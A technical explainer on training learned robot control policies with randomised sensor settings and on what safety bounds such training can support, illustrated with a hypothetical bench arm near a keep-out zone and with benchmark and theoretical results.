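# Certifying learned robot control policies against sensor changes by randomising sensors in training

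## Learned robot policies, sensor changes and safety cases

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot. Engineers fit it to human demonstrations or let it improve by trial and error, often in a simulator, where failures do no damage. The physical robot's sensors never exactly match the simulated ones. For example, its camera may sit slightly to one side, its joint sensors may read slightly high, or its images may arrive late. A common remedy is domain randomisation, in which engineers train the policy across many versions of the simulator with somewhat different sensors, hoping that the range covers the real ones.

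Randomising sensors in training often lets a robot do its job despite sensor changes, but it is harder to base a safety guarantee on this method. Anyone who installs a robot arm near people has to state an upper limit on how often the arm will enter prohibited areas, and the conditions under which that limit holds.

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm on a bench moves parts from a tray to a fixture. A single camera on a post about a metre away supplies its images, and sensors called encoders measure its joint angles. The gripper must stay out of a marked keep-out zone beside the fixture, where a person may reach in. If somebody knocks the post and turns the camera by two degrees, objects one metre away appear to move by about 3.5 centimetres.

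### The policy and its closed loop

Some policies take as input an estimate of where the arm and the objects are, while others map camera images and joint readings directly to commands. Lee (2026), in the graduate lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that the direct kind avoids a hand-built estimator but is harder to validate, because one network has to learn both which features matter and how to act on them.

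A little notation helps. Let s be the state, meaning the true positions and speeds of the arm and the objects. Let ξ be the sensor setting, one concrete value for every sensor property of interest, such as camera pose, noise level, bias and delay. The observation o that reaches the policy is then

o = g(s, ξ),

where the function g, the observation model, describes how the sensors turn a state into readings. (With noise, g also involves a random draw; with delay, s has to include the last few moments as well as the present one.) The letter ξ comes from Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, a review of the field, where it stands for every adjustable property of a simulator, masses and friction included.

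The policy π receives o and nothing else. It issues the command π(o), so the same state under two sensor settings can produce two different commands. If f describes how the robot moves, one step of the whole system is

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(g(sₜ, ξ))).

In this closed loop, each command moves the robot, and the movement changes what the sensors report next. This feedback normally helps, because the policy can correct a slip on the next step, but the policy corrects towards what the sensors report. If the turned camera places the fixture 3.5 centimetres to the left, the arm will settle 3.5 centimetres to the left, and its readings will show no error.

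Errors can also grow. Suppose that a sensing fault adds an error δ to the robot's position at every step, and that the control loop multiplies the existing error by λ, so that eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + δ. If δ is one millimetre, the error levels off at ten millimetres when λ is 0.9, but exceeds 1.1 metres after fifty steps when λ is 1.1. Fifty steps take one to five seconds for a policy running at the 10 to 50 commands per second that Lee mentions. Real arms are more complicated than this model, but for them too, the size of the sensing error alone does not determine the size of the motion error.

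With learned policies, small errors also carry the robot into situations that were rare in the training data, where the policy's commands tend to be worse, and the worse commands carry the robot further off course. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as the standard problem of compounding errors. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied policies that copy an expert's demonstrations. They proved that there are systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet any smooth and deterministic copy makes larger errors in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. Ways to avoid this include using demonstrations that cover a sufficiently wide range of situations. The theorem concerns errors of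 learning rather than miscalibrated cameras, but it shows that small command errors can grow even when the robot is stable.

The effect of a sensor error also depends on where it enters the control loop. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO, a standard set of simulated table-top tasks, to test nine policies that act on images and a written instruction. When they added noise to the hand position reported to the policy, success barely changed (0.931 at the middle noise level, against 0.932 without noise), apparently because most of the policies located the arm by sight. When they fed the same noise to the low-level controller that drives the joints, one policy's success fell from 0.960 to 0.470 at a noise level of two centimetres. They note that a real encoder fault corrupts the input to both the policy and the controller at once.

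### Everyday causes of sensor shift

Sensor shift is any difference between the sensors used in training and those used in deployment. Most causes are mundane, such as someone bumping a camera. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Checkerboard No More* that operators must recalibrate at every installation and that deployed systems "degrade without warning once a camera shifts". Recalibration does not remove the problem, because even a two-centimetre error is large near a keep-out zone, and their automatic method got below that in only 76% of 25 camera placements on a real robot. A conventional checkerboard routine with the same number of steps did so in 40%.

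Calibration also drifts even when nobody touches the sensors. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists temperature changes, mechanical wear and firmware updates among the causes. *RoboCap* (2026) describes a multi-camera recording device that is calibrated in the factory at room temperature, and reports that heat and mechanical stress undo some of that calibration in the field. At a range of 0.65 metres, a one-pixel error in matching a point between two of its cameras shifts the estimated depth by roughly a centimetre. Repairs also change the calibration, because a replacement camera of the same model will have a slightly different lens and sit slightly differently in its bracket.

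Delay is easy to overlook because simulators tend to hide it. Lee explains that many advance the physics only after the policy has returned its command, so computation appears to take no time. A physical arm keeps moving while the policy computes. At half a metre per second, a delay of 100 milliseconds means the arm has travelled five centimetres since the camera took the picture. When Cui and colleagues delivered commands 400 milliseconds late in a pilot run, one policy's success rate fell from 97% to 1%. They left delay out of the scored benchmark because software around the policy can correct for it by waiting for the arm to settle before planning again, a remedy suited to scenes in which nothing else moves.

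### Domain randomisation, from 2016 to routine use

In its simplest form, the technique needs only one extra line in the training program, which draws a random sensor setting (camera position and angle, noise level, bias and delay) before each practice run. The policy attempts the task under that setting, and the learning algorithm then adjusts the policy. Over many runs, the algorithm favours behaviour that does well on average across the settings over behaviour that depends on one exact camera position.

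Randomising simulations in training is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Jakobi and others, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first transfer of a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. Modern work begins with *CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), which trained a drone policy on renderings of artificial corridors with random textures, lighting and furniture, then flew a real drone through real corridors without using any real images in training. The drone did better than the baseline methods but still had some collisions.

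Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation*, randomised the camera while training a network to locate objects on a table. For each training image, they placed the camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, tilted it by up to 0.1 radians (almost six degrees) and scaled its field of view by up to 5%. The average error on real photographs was 1.3 centimetres, compared with 2.0 without the camera randomisation. A robot using the detectors picked up its target in 38 of 40 attempts. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, extended the approach to the physics. They randomised 95 parameters, including sensor noise and the time between commands, and transferred the resulting policy to a real arm that pushed a puck across a table.

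In the best-known result of the period, *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another, and counted successes in a row up to 50. The median over ten trials on the real hand was 13 with everything randomised and 0 with nothing randomised. Noise on the observations mattered most when cameras tracked the block, where leaving it out of training cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5. The simulated hand had a median of 50, so randomisation narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but did not close it.

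Randomising sensors in training is now routine. Lee's notes list sensor bias, sensor noise and observation delay among the common choices, and add that the technique "does not guarantee robustness to arbitrary conditions". Cui and colleagues found an example of this limit when they compared two policies with the same architecture, one of which had received further training with varied scene cameras. That policy did much better than the other when they moved the scene camera (0.787 against 0.590), but no better when they disturbed the camera on the robot's wrist, which the extra training had not varied.

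### What a safety case asks for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The people who have to accept or refuse the risk, such as a regulator or a factory's safety engineer, did not train the policy, so they need to be able to check each step. The argument must include a bound, which is a stated limit on something harmful, together with the assumptions under which the limit holds. For the arm on the bench, the bound might be that for every camera angle within two degrees of the installed one, the gripper enters the keep-out zone in at most one run in a thousand, provided that the parts, lighting and speed stay within listed ranges. The assumptions have to be stated as part of the claim so that readers can tell when it no longer applies.

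In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) consider it impractical to prove that a complex learned system never fails, and argue for proving that its residual risk is below a threshold. Residual risk is the probability that a scenario the robot will actually meet is unsafe. As examples of thresholds, they cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft and 10⁻⁴ per item for robots that handle objects. In their view, averaging the results of many simulated tests does not prove that the risk is below the threshold, because the simulator only approximates the robot and its surroundings, and the estimate may be too low.

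The field mostly publishes benchmark scores, which fall well short of the evidence a safety case needs, partly because they depend heavily on conditions that the headline number leaves out. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success on LIBERO tasks fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, with camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position among the most damaging. Newer policies do better, but the gap remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% success for one policy on the standard tasks and 65.67% under changed camera viewpoints. In tests by Cui and colleagues, pooled success fell from 0.932 on the unaltered robot to 0.767 at the middle of five severity levels and 0.509 at the harshest.

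Another problem is that success scores measure task completion, not safety. At the mildest of those levels, which includes a two-degree camera twist, pooled success fell by less than two percentage points. This result does not show whether the gripper stayed out of a keep-out zone, because a run that passes through forbidden space still counts as a success if the bowl reaches the plate. Even as a measure of task completion, a score can look more precise than it is. Cui and colleagues ran 168,000 episodes at the middle level, and treating them as independent gives an interval of 0.765 to 0.769. However, the episodes came from only forty tasks, and accounting for that makes the interval about twelve times wider.

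Domain randomisation is a way of training a policy, while a bound is a statement about the finished policy that is true or false however the policy was trained. In the OpenAI hand experiments, randomisation raised the median number of successes in a row from 0 to 13, which is strong evidence for the method. But the ten trials behind that median, all with the same policy, ranged from 1 to 50 successes in a row, so nobody could have predicted from the training method how soon the hand would drop the block.

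Can training with randomised sensors support a bound on what the arm will do when its camera has moved, and what else is needed before a safety case can rely on that bound? The necessary link between the training and the bound might be a property of the training itself, a test of the finished policy, a mathematical proof about the network, or some combination of these. Each will bring its own assumptions about the sensors and the simulator.

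## Deciding which sensor changes and which behaviour the bound must cover

The claim that a policy is "robust to sensor changes" is too vague to check. For a camera, for example, developers must specify how far it may turn, whether it may turn while the arm is moving, what the arm must then avoid doing, and whether the guarantee holds for every camera angle or only for most of them. They have to settle these questions before testing because the answers determine what evidence the claim needs.

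Suppose the builders of the hypothetical arm on the bench want to cover five sensor properties. The ranges below are invented. The last column assumes that objects are one metre from the camera and that the gripper is 0.7 metres from the arm's base and moves at half a metre per second.

| Sensor property | Range | Effect at the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Camera yaw (turning left or right) | ±3° | Objects appear 5.2 cm to one side |
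| Camera position | ±10 mm along each axis | Objects appear about 1 cm out of place |
| Exposure gain | 0.7 to 1.4 times normal | Images are 30% darker or 40% brighter |
| Encoder bias | ±0.01 rad (0.57°) on each joint | An error at the base joint misplaces the gripper by 7 mm |
| Delay | 0 to 60 ms | The gripper has moved 3 cm since the picture |

A sensor setting ξ takes one value from each row (one per axis or joint where there are several). The sensor range Ξ is the set of all settings the rows allow. An episode is one attempt to move a part from the tray to the fixture, and it counts as a failure if the gripper enters the keep-out zone at any moment. The builders' target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 episodes, at 95% confidence.

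### Choosing the properties and their ranges

A list of sensor properties is easier to check for gaps if it starts from physical causes. *STRONG-VLA* (Xie, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for 16 kinds of image disturbance. Thermal noise and unstable automatic exposure alter the brightness and grain of a picture, dirt on the lens hides part of the scene, and calibration errors shift or rotate the image. The bench arm's table has no row for dirt, so no bound over Ξ covers a dirty lens.

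Where to draw the line between the sensors and their surroundings is also a choice. *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (Yang, Finn and Sadigh, 2025) writes the observation as o(s; E), where E contains the camera pose, the lighting and the clutter on the table. This is the previous section's g(s, ξ) with more included in the second argument. The bench arm's builders leave lighting and clutter out of ξ and list them among the operating conditions. They still have to check for overlap between the two, because a dim room and a low exposure gain both darken the picture, and together they can make it darker than either limit allows for.

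Data sheets supply some of the ranges. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second, the latest picture can be 33 milliseconds old when the policy starts computing. The policy in *ZimaBlue* (2026) originally took 450 milliseconds to compute its commands, and its developers cut this to 33. Even the faster version, paired with that camera, could have a total delay of 66 milliseconds, which exceeds the bench arm's 60-millisecond limit.

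For the camera mount, the builders can work from the mechanical drawings. If two screws 20 millimetres apart hold the camera, and one can sit half a millimetre out of line, the camera can be 1.4 degrees off even if nobody has knocked it.

Calibration records do the same for the encoders. *Screw Attention* (2026) reports that the factory's geometric model of Franka arms, which are common in research, misplaces the hand by 3.3 to 8.8 millimetres on average. That error corresponds to joint offsets of about 0.2 to 0.4 degrees. The bench arm's limit of 0.57 degrees covers those averages, but an individual arm's offsets can be larger.

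Averages also mislead when the records come from many robots. The Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026), in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, studied robots with inconsistent joint zero positions. Offsets that averaged zero across the training data did not cancel out, and the resulting policy succeeded in only 20% of trials. When the robot running the policy was miscalibrated, all 30 trials failed. The team advises operators to record calibration versions and check the joint readings at a reference pose before deployment. Those checks would also provide a spread of values for setting a range.

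Field logs record knocks and repairs that don't appear in design drawings, but only those that somebody noticed. Training on a wider range of sensor changes covers more of these, but the policy then has to work across the whole range. If the range is too narrow, a single knock can move a sensor outside it, where the safety claim no longer applies.

The ranges also have to hold when sensor properties change together. In *LIBERO-Plus*, OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that acts on images and a written instruction, succeeded in 57.3% of trials with a moved camera and 71.5% with degraded images. With both changes it succeeded in 36.7%, somewhat less than the product of the two rates, 41%. Testing each change separately would not reveal a success rate that low, so the builders also need tests that vary several properties at once.

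### Which sensor changes hurt current policies most

Much of the public evidence comes from the same benchmark. Its creators generated 14,000 variants of the 40 LIBERO tasks in seven families: camera viewpoint, image noise, lighting, background, the robot's starting pose, the layout of objects and the wording of the instruction. They then removed variants that all or most of their baseline policies could solve, which left 10,030. This filtering makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the same changes, so its success rates do not estimate how often a robot would fail in service.

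Several newer policies have been tested on the benchmark, including those in *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026). The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the families. None of these policies had been trained on the benchmark's altered scenes.

| Policy | Figures from | Camera | Image noise | Lighting | Background | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | *LIBERO-Plus* | 56.4 | 75.8 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 31.9 |
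| PLaW-VLA | *PLaW-VLA* | 41.5 | 55.2 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 73.5 |
| Leap-VLA | *Leap-VLA* | 77.2 | 82.6 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 68.4 |
| π0.5 | *ZimaBlue* | 78.4 | 89.0 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 73.6 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | *ZimaBlue* | 83.1 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 55.1 |
| ZimaBlue | *ZimaBlue* | 58.1 | 93.1 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 88.9 |

For every policy here except Leap-VLA, moving the camera does more damage than any other change to the images. Lighting usually matters little, and *StellaVLA* (2026) describes lighting as close to saturation. Leap-VLA shows the reverse pattern, which its developers attribute to overfitting to the colours and brightness of the training images. The bench arm's builders therefore cannot drop exposure gain from their list just because other people's policies tolerate it.

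In the starting-pose family, the arm actually starts in a different pose and its encoders report that pose correctly, so the figures in that column don't measure the effect of encoder bias.

*AnyCamVLA* (Heo, Woo and colleagues, 2026) cites the benchmark for success rates that fall from over 90% to below 30% when the camera moves. The benchmark paper's initial analysis covered ten policies, six of which started above 90%. Only three of those six fell below 30% under camera changes: UniVLA from 95.2% to 4.3%, π0 from 94.2% to 15.8%, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera from 95.3% to 16.8%. The other three fell to between 57% and 60%.

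The π0 result is also in doubt. In *HOMEWARD*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran all 1,599 camera variants of the final benchmark and measured 68.0% for π0, where the original paper reported 13.8%. For the standard OpenVLA-OFT they measured 62.5%, fairly close to the original 56.4%, but only 22.0% under the largest camera shifts. A fall from above 90% to below 30% therefore does occur for some policies and for large camera movements, but is not typical of camera changes.

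Policies without a wrist camera are the closest match to the bench arm, which has a single fixed camera, and they do badly when the camera moves. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) blanked out the wrist camera of π0.5 and trained it with the scene camera in one place. Its success rate fell from 91.1% to 16.8% under the benchmark's camera changes. The rate was 1.1% when the camera moved nearer or farther, 13.2% when it moved around the scene and 45.7% when it rotated in place. On a real robot, a policy trained from three camera placements succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from those placements and 48 of 90 from three new ones.

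Most of these movements are much larger than those of the bench arm's camera, which turns by up to 3 degrees and shifts by a centimetre. The benchmark turns the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, moves it 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and increases its distance by up to a factor of two. The figures are a good reason to put camera pose first on the list, but they do not predict how well the arm would perform within its own range of camera movement.

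The benchmark does not test delay or encoder bias, and the evidence on them is thinner. In *RAVEL* (2026), a policy handling moving objects succeeded in 46.9% of 450 episodes when its images were two control steps old and 31.1% when they were eight steps old. But *vla.cpp* (2026) reports nine or ten successes out of ten on another task at every delay from zero to two seconds. Ten episodes are too few to rule out a substantial loss, but the effect of delay does depend on the task. With encoder bias, the policy in *Screw Attention* lost less than two percentage points at joint offsets of 0.25 and 0.5 degrees and deteriorated sharply at larger offsets. The bench arm's limit of 0.57 degrees is just above the range in which that policy did well.

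### How each property varies in time

A range of ±3 degrees limits how far a camera's angle can change but does not specify when. A knocked camera stays crooked until somebody straightens it, exposure may differ between episodes, pixel noise changes with every picture, and a warming bracket drifts slowly. The same range can lead to quite different behaviour depending on when the changes occur.

In the previous section's error model, eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + δ, a constant sensing error of one millimetre per step built up to a position error of ten millimetres when λ was 0.9. If the sensing error is instead drawn at random at every step, with mean zero and a standard deviation of one millimetre, the draws partly cancel, and the position error has a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − λ²), or about 2.3 millimetres. Testing with per-step noise therefore underestimates the position error of a robot installed with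 a constant bias of the same size.

A constant error does have one advantage, which is that a policy with some memory can discover it. *Reflective VLA* (2026) describes tests in which every command to the robot carried an error of up to 10 millimetres along each axis and up to 3 degrees of rotation, drawn once per run and then held constant. No single picture reveals such an error, but a comparison of past commands with the movements that followed does. (The error there was in the commands rather than the sensors, but the same logic applies to a constant sensor bias if the policy has some independent way to see the result.)

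Whether a property is redrawn for each episode or stays constant for each robot doesn't change the average failure rate, but it matters to the people nearby. If 99 of 100 identical arms never fail, and the other has a badly turned camera and fails in one episode out of ten, the fleet's failure rate is 1 in 1,000 episodes, which meets the target. But the person working beside that arm faces a risk a hundred times higher than the fleet average.

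For the bench arm, the builders assume that each episode draws new values for all five properties, independently and uniformly from their ranges, and that these values stay fixed throughout the episode. This assumption makes testing simple, but it describes a large, varied fleet better than one particular robot, and it leaves out changes during an episode.

### Choosing the behaviour to limit

The builders care about the gripper entering the keep-out zone, but other quantities are easier to measure or to prove things about. One is action change, the difference between the command under a shifted sensor and the command that the policy would have given in the same state under the installed setting ξ₀:

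‖π(g(s, ξ)) − π(g(s, ξ₀))‖.

It suits proofs because it involves only the sensors and the network, with no model of how the robot moves, but this also makes it an indirect measure of safety. Lyu and colleagues found that under a shifted camera the first planned movement still pointed within 1 to 4 degrees of the right direction, while its length was off by 17 to 28%. Under the benchmark's camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79.7% of one group of tasks but only 35.3% of a group of longer ones.

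A policy can even seem to discount a bad sensor and still follow it. Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, studied policies trained on noisy readings of an object's position. Such a policy also infers where the object is from the arm's own position, since the people who gave the demonstrations were steering towards the object. It gives the reading a weight of

α = V / (V + s²),

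where s² is the variance of the reading's noise and V is the variance of the error in the estimate from the arm's position. If the two are equal, α is one half, and a reading that is two centimetres off should shift the policy's estimate by one centimetre.

This protection weakens in the closed loop. In a simplified case, the object is at x, the reading is off by b, and the policy's other clue is the arm's present position p. The arm moves towards α(x + b) + (1 − α)p and stops only when that expression equals p, which happens at p = x + b. The arm ends up off by the full error, whatever the value of α, because its own position now matches the faulty reading. Real policies do not all fit this simplified case exactly. All 15 that passed Malili's preset checks responded to a lasting offset by more than α, and 8 of them followed it fully.

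A bound on the gripper's position is more closely tied to safety. If the gripper's normal path stays at least six centimetres from the keep-out zone, and a proof shows that no setting in Ξ moves the gripper more than five centimetres off that path, the gripper cannot enter the zone. However, a policy that fails to meet the bound may still be safe, because the gripper can stray 20 centimetres in the other direction without endangering anyone.

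The previous section noted that a run can succeed at its task and still be dangerous. A run can also fail its task without doing any harm. In real-robot tests by Heo and colleagues, a policy tested with a new camera position still brought the hand close to the object but could not grasp it precisely. That counts as a failed task, but it may be harmless if the keep-out zone is elsewhere.

Total reward, the score that reinforcement learning maximises, combines success and safety in one number. Suppose an episode earns 1 point for a placed part and loses 10 for entering the zone. A policy that places the part in 90% of episodes and never enters the zone averages 0.90. A second policy that places it in 99.5% of episodes and enters the zone in the other 0.5% averages 0.945. The second policy has the higher reward even though its failure rate is five times the permitted rate.

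### Every setting, most settings or the average

Let r(ξ) be the probability that an episode fails under sensor setting ξ, with the remaining chance coming from things like where the parts lie in the tray. A bound of 1 in 1,000 can then take at least three forms:

- Every setting: r(ξ) ≤ 0.001 for all ξ in Ξ.
- Most settings: r(ξ) ≤ 0.001 for at least, say, 99% of the settings drawn from a test distribution D.
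- The average: the mean of r(ξ) over D is at most 0.001. This mean is also the probability that an episode fails when its setting is a random draw from D.

A policy can meet one of these bounds without meeting the others. Suppose only the camera yaw changes, and it is spread uniformly between −3 and 3 degrees. Policy A fails in 5% of episodes when the yaw is between 2.9 and 3 degrees, and never fails otherwise. That band is one sixtieth of the range, so A averages 0.83 failures per 1,000 episodes and meets the average bound. It does not meet the bound for every setting, because its failure rate in the band is fifty times the limit, or the bound for 99% of settings, because only 98.3% of settings are within the limit. Policy B fails in 0.9 of every 1,000 episodes at every yaw, so it meets all three bounds even though its average is worse than A's.

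The average also depends on D. If the camera post tends to sag to one side, so that half of all installations fall in the bad band, policy A fails in 25 episodes per 1,000 and B in 0.9. A bound that holds for every setting is valid under any distribution inside Ξ. An average bound limits individual settings only loosely. If the average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, up to a tenth of the settings could have a failure rate of 1 in 100.

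Benchmark scores depend on the same choice of weights. As *DIVA* (2026) explains, the official overall score for LIBERO-Plus counts every variant equally, so families with more variants count for more. *ZimaBlue* gives each of the seven families equal weight. For a version of OpenVLA-OFT with extra training on altered scenes, the two methods give 79.5% and 80.7% on the same results. The difference is small only because no family is much larger than the rest.

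A bound for every setting is the strongest of the three and the hardest to establish, because the policy can do badly in a band of settings that lies between the ones tested. The bench arm's builders bound the average instead. They claim that when the five sensor properties are drawn uniformly from their ranges and stay constant for the episode, the probability that the gripper enters the keep-out zone is at most 0.001. The 95% confidence level means that the test procedure gives a wrong bound in at most 5% of repeated uses, not that 95% of camera positions are safe. A workshop with a single arm, whose camera has settled at 2.9 degrees, would need the bound for every setting.

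## Training with randomised sensors and what it guarantees by itself

The builders of the bench arm have a list of sensor properties, a range for each and a target failure rate, but no policy yet. They can train one using domain randomisation. Theorists have proved guarantees about policies trained this way, but none of those below limits how often a learned policy on a real arm moves the gripper into the keep-out zone, though some come closer than others. With such a guarantee, the builders could base the safety case on the training alone.

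### The training procedure

The builders first write each sensor property into the simulator's observation model g. For yaw and position, they move the virtual camera. For exposure, they multiply the pixel values by the gain and cap them at the camera's maximum, so at a gain of 1.4 every pixel above 71% of full brightness turns white. For encoder bias, they add a constant to each joint reading. For delay, they need a queue of past images rendered at fine time steps. At 20 commands per second, a simulator that renders only one image per command cannot represent delays between 0 and 50 milliseconds.

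They then choose a training distribution μ over the sensor settings, most simply the uniform distribution over Ξ. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a setting ξ from μ, and the policy runs for H steps. The learning algorithm uses the rewards from many episodes to look for the policy

π_DR = arg max over π of E[R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H)], with ξ drawn from μ,

where aₜ is the command at step t and R is the reward for one step. The expectation E averages over the sensor settings and over everything else that varies, such as where the parts lie in the tray.

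How often the simulator redraws a sensor property affects what the policy learns. If it redraws an encoder's error at every step, the policy can learn to average recent readings. Averaging 100 readings reduces independent errors of 10 millimetres to about 1 millimetre, but it does not correct a real encoder that reads 10 millimetres too high all day. The simulator should therefore draw biases once per episode and pixel noise once per image.

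Training with randomised sensors makes policies more robust to sensor changes, but mainly to those included in the training, as camera tests by Cui and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues showed.

### How wide to randomise

Widening the training range makes the policy less precise, even on an arm whose camera is perfectly straight. Suppose the policy takes one picture of the tray before reaching for a part, and the parts lie around the centre of the tray with a standard deviation of two centimetres. To keep its squared error low, the policy should aim for a weighted average of the part's position in the picture and the centre of the tray. The best weight for the picture is V/(V + s²), as in Malili's work, where V is now the variance of the part's position and s² is the variance of the camera's error.

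That weight is 0.94 when yaw is spread evenly over ±0.5 degrees and 0.30 when it is spread evenly over ±3 degrees. The policy trained on the wider range has learned to rely less on its camera, which is correct for that range but causes larger errors when the camera is exactly straight. For a part two centimetres from the centre, the narrowly trained policy then aims about 1 millimetre short and the widely trained one about 14 millimetres short.

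*Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) introduced DORAEMON, a method that chooses the width automatically. DORAEMON starts with a narrow distribution μ and widens it in small steps, making it as spread out as possible while keeping the policy's success rate under μ above a chosen threshold. The final width gives a useful indication of what the policy can handle, but the success rate is an average over μ, so with a threshold of 90% the policy could fail at every setting in a tenth of the distribution. The method also doesn't take the real camera mount into account, so the builders have to check that the final distribution covers the Ξ they wrote down.

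A policy avoids much of the loss from a wide range of sensor settings if it can work out its own setting. On the bench arm, a camera yaw of 3 degrees shifts the apparent positions of both the gripper and the fixture by 52 millimetres. The encoders give a separate estimate of the gripper's position, which is wrong by at most 7 millimetres if only the base joint is biased. Comparing the two estimates therefore gives the camera's offset to within 7 millimetres instead of 52.

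Some properties take several observations to infer. A policy cannot tell how old a single picture is, but it can work this out by comparing a series of pictures with the commands that came before. This is why developers often use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a policy can identify its environment and adapt its behaviour. Developers do not have to program the identification, because the training rewards any policy that does it.

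### A guarantee about lost reward

Chen and colleagues also proved the best-known theorems about domain randomisation. They model the simulator as a set of M possible worlds with the same states, commands and rewards but different dynamics. The real robot is one of these worlds, but nobody knows which. Training returns the policy with the highest average reward across the M worlds, all weighted equally. They define the sim-to-real gap as how much less reward this policy collects in the real world than the best policy for that world would. If each step earns at most one point, the gap cannot exceed the number of steps, H.

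Their central theorem limits the gap to the order of

T √(M³ H log(MH)),

where T is the largest expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other, using the best policy for the trip. The gap therefore grows more slowly than the length of the episode, and the loss per step shrinks towards zero. If every two worlds differ clearly in how some state responds to some command, the gap grows only with a power of log H. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can do better than the order of √(TMH) on every set of worlds, so the square root of H is unavoidable in general.

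The proof assumes only that no other policy has a higher average reward than the trained policy. Suppose a policy with memory can be constructed that loses at most C in every world. One such policy might try informative commands, rule out the worlds that do not fit the responses, and then follow the best policy for the world that remains. The trained policy has at least as high an average reward, so its average loss is also at most C, and its losses over all M worlds add up to at most MC. Since none of these losses is negative, its loss in the real world is at most MC.

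Memory matters in this argument because a policy without it cannot rule out any of the possible sensor configurations, and in the worst case it keeps losing reward at the same rate for the whole episode. The theorem is also awkward for safety because the policy used in the proof explores on the real robot, and mistakes made while exploring count as small, acceptable losses.

The theorem's most important assumption is that the real system is in the randomised set. If the bench arm's camera is turned by 3.5 degrees, or has dirt on its lens, the theorem does not apply. It also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, which nobody can verify for a neural network. Finally, T has to be finite, so the robot must be able to recover from anything. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for robotics because a mechanical arm can always move back to an earlier position, but that does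 not undo an injury the gripper has caused to a person's hand. They show that without the assumption that T is finite, the gap can be of order H.

The formula's limit is far too high to be useful for a short bench-arm task. Suppose an episode lasts 20 seconds, or 400 steps, and take T as 10 steps and the theorem's unstated constant as one. For 100 simulated worlds, the limit is about 650,000 points, but the largest possible loss is 400. Even for two worlds, the limit is about 1,460. With 100 worlds, an episode would have to last about four years before the limit fell below the largest possible loss. The theorem serves its purpose of explaining why the method can work as tasks get longer, but it does not show how well a particular arm will perform.

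Lost reward gives an upper bound on the probability of failure if the robot earns one point for each step outside the keep-out zone and none for each step inside it. If the best policy never enters the zone, the lost reward equals the expected number of steps inside, and the probability of entering at all is no larger than that. The bench arm's target then requires a loss of at most 0.001 points, and no plausible constants make the formula give a value anywhere near that low.

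Real sensor settings vary continuously, so the set of worlds is infinite. For this case, Chen and colleagues assume that the policy's total reward changes smoothly within a neighbourhood of worlds close to the real one. The main term of their limit is then divided by the probability that training draws a world from that neighbourhood. If the bench arm has six joints, its sensor setting has twelve numbers: one for yaw, three for camera position, one for gain, six for encoder bias and one for delay. A neighbourhood that covers a tenth of each range has a probability of 10⁻¹², which makes the main term a trillion times larger. Doubling all the ranges multiplies it by another 4,096. This is an upper limit, and real policies do not get worse at that rate, but the guarantee is weakest for the kind of randomisation practitioners use, which varies many parameters over wide ranges.

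### Fitting the distribution to real data

Instead of choosing ranges by hand, developers can record how the real robot moves and fit μ to the recordings. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analysed a version of this in which μ is a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters. The data are transitions (s, a, s′), meaning a state, a command and the state that followed. The method picks the μ that maximises

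Σ log E[P_ξ(s′ | s, a)], with ξ drawn from μ,

where P_ξ is the simulator's probability for that transition and the sum runs over all the recorded ones. Earlier experiments, which they cite, found that one method of this kind, DROPO, transferred better to the target system than hand-chosen uniform ranges.

They proved that as the data grow, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters ξ* and its spread shrinks to zero. This requires that the true parameters lie in the simulator's class, that transition probabilities vary continuously with the parameters, that the search covers a bounded region, and that every recorded transition has a reasonable probability under every candidate μ, though they show how to weaken this last condition. The recordings must also include movements that distinguish the true parameters from all others. The result is asymptotic, so the builders cannot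 use it to work out how many recordings their arm needs.

When the distribution μ has shrunk to a single point, it describes the arm as it was on the day of the recordings. A policy trained on it has not seen other camera angles, so the next knock to the camera post will take it outside the conditions it was trained on. Builders who fit μ to data still need to widen it to cover changes that may happen later.

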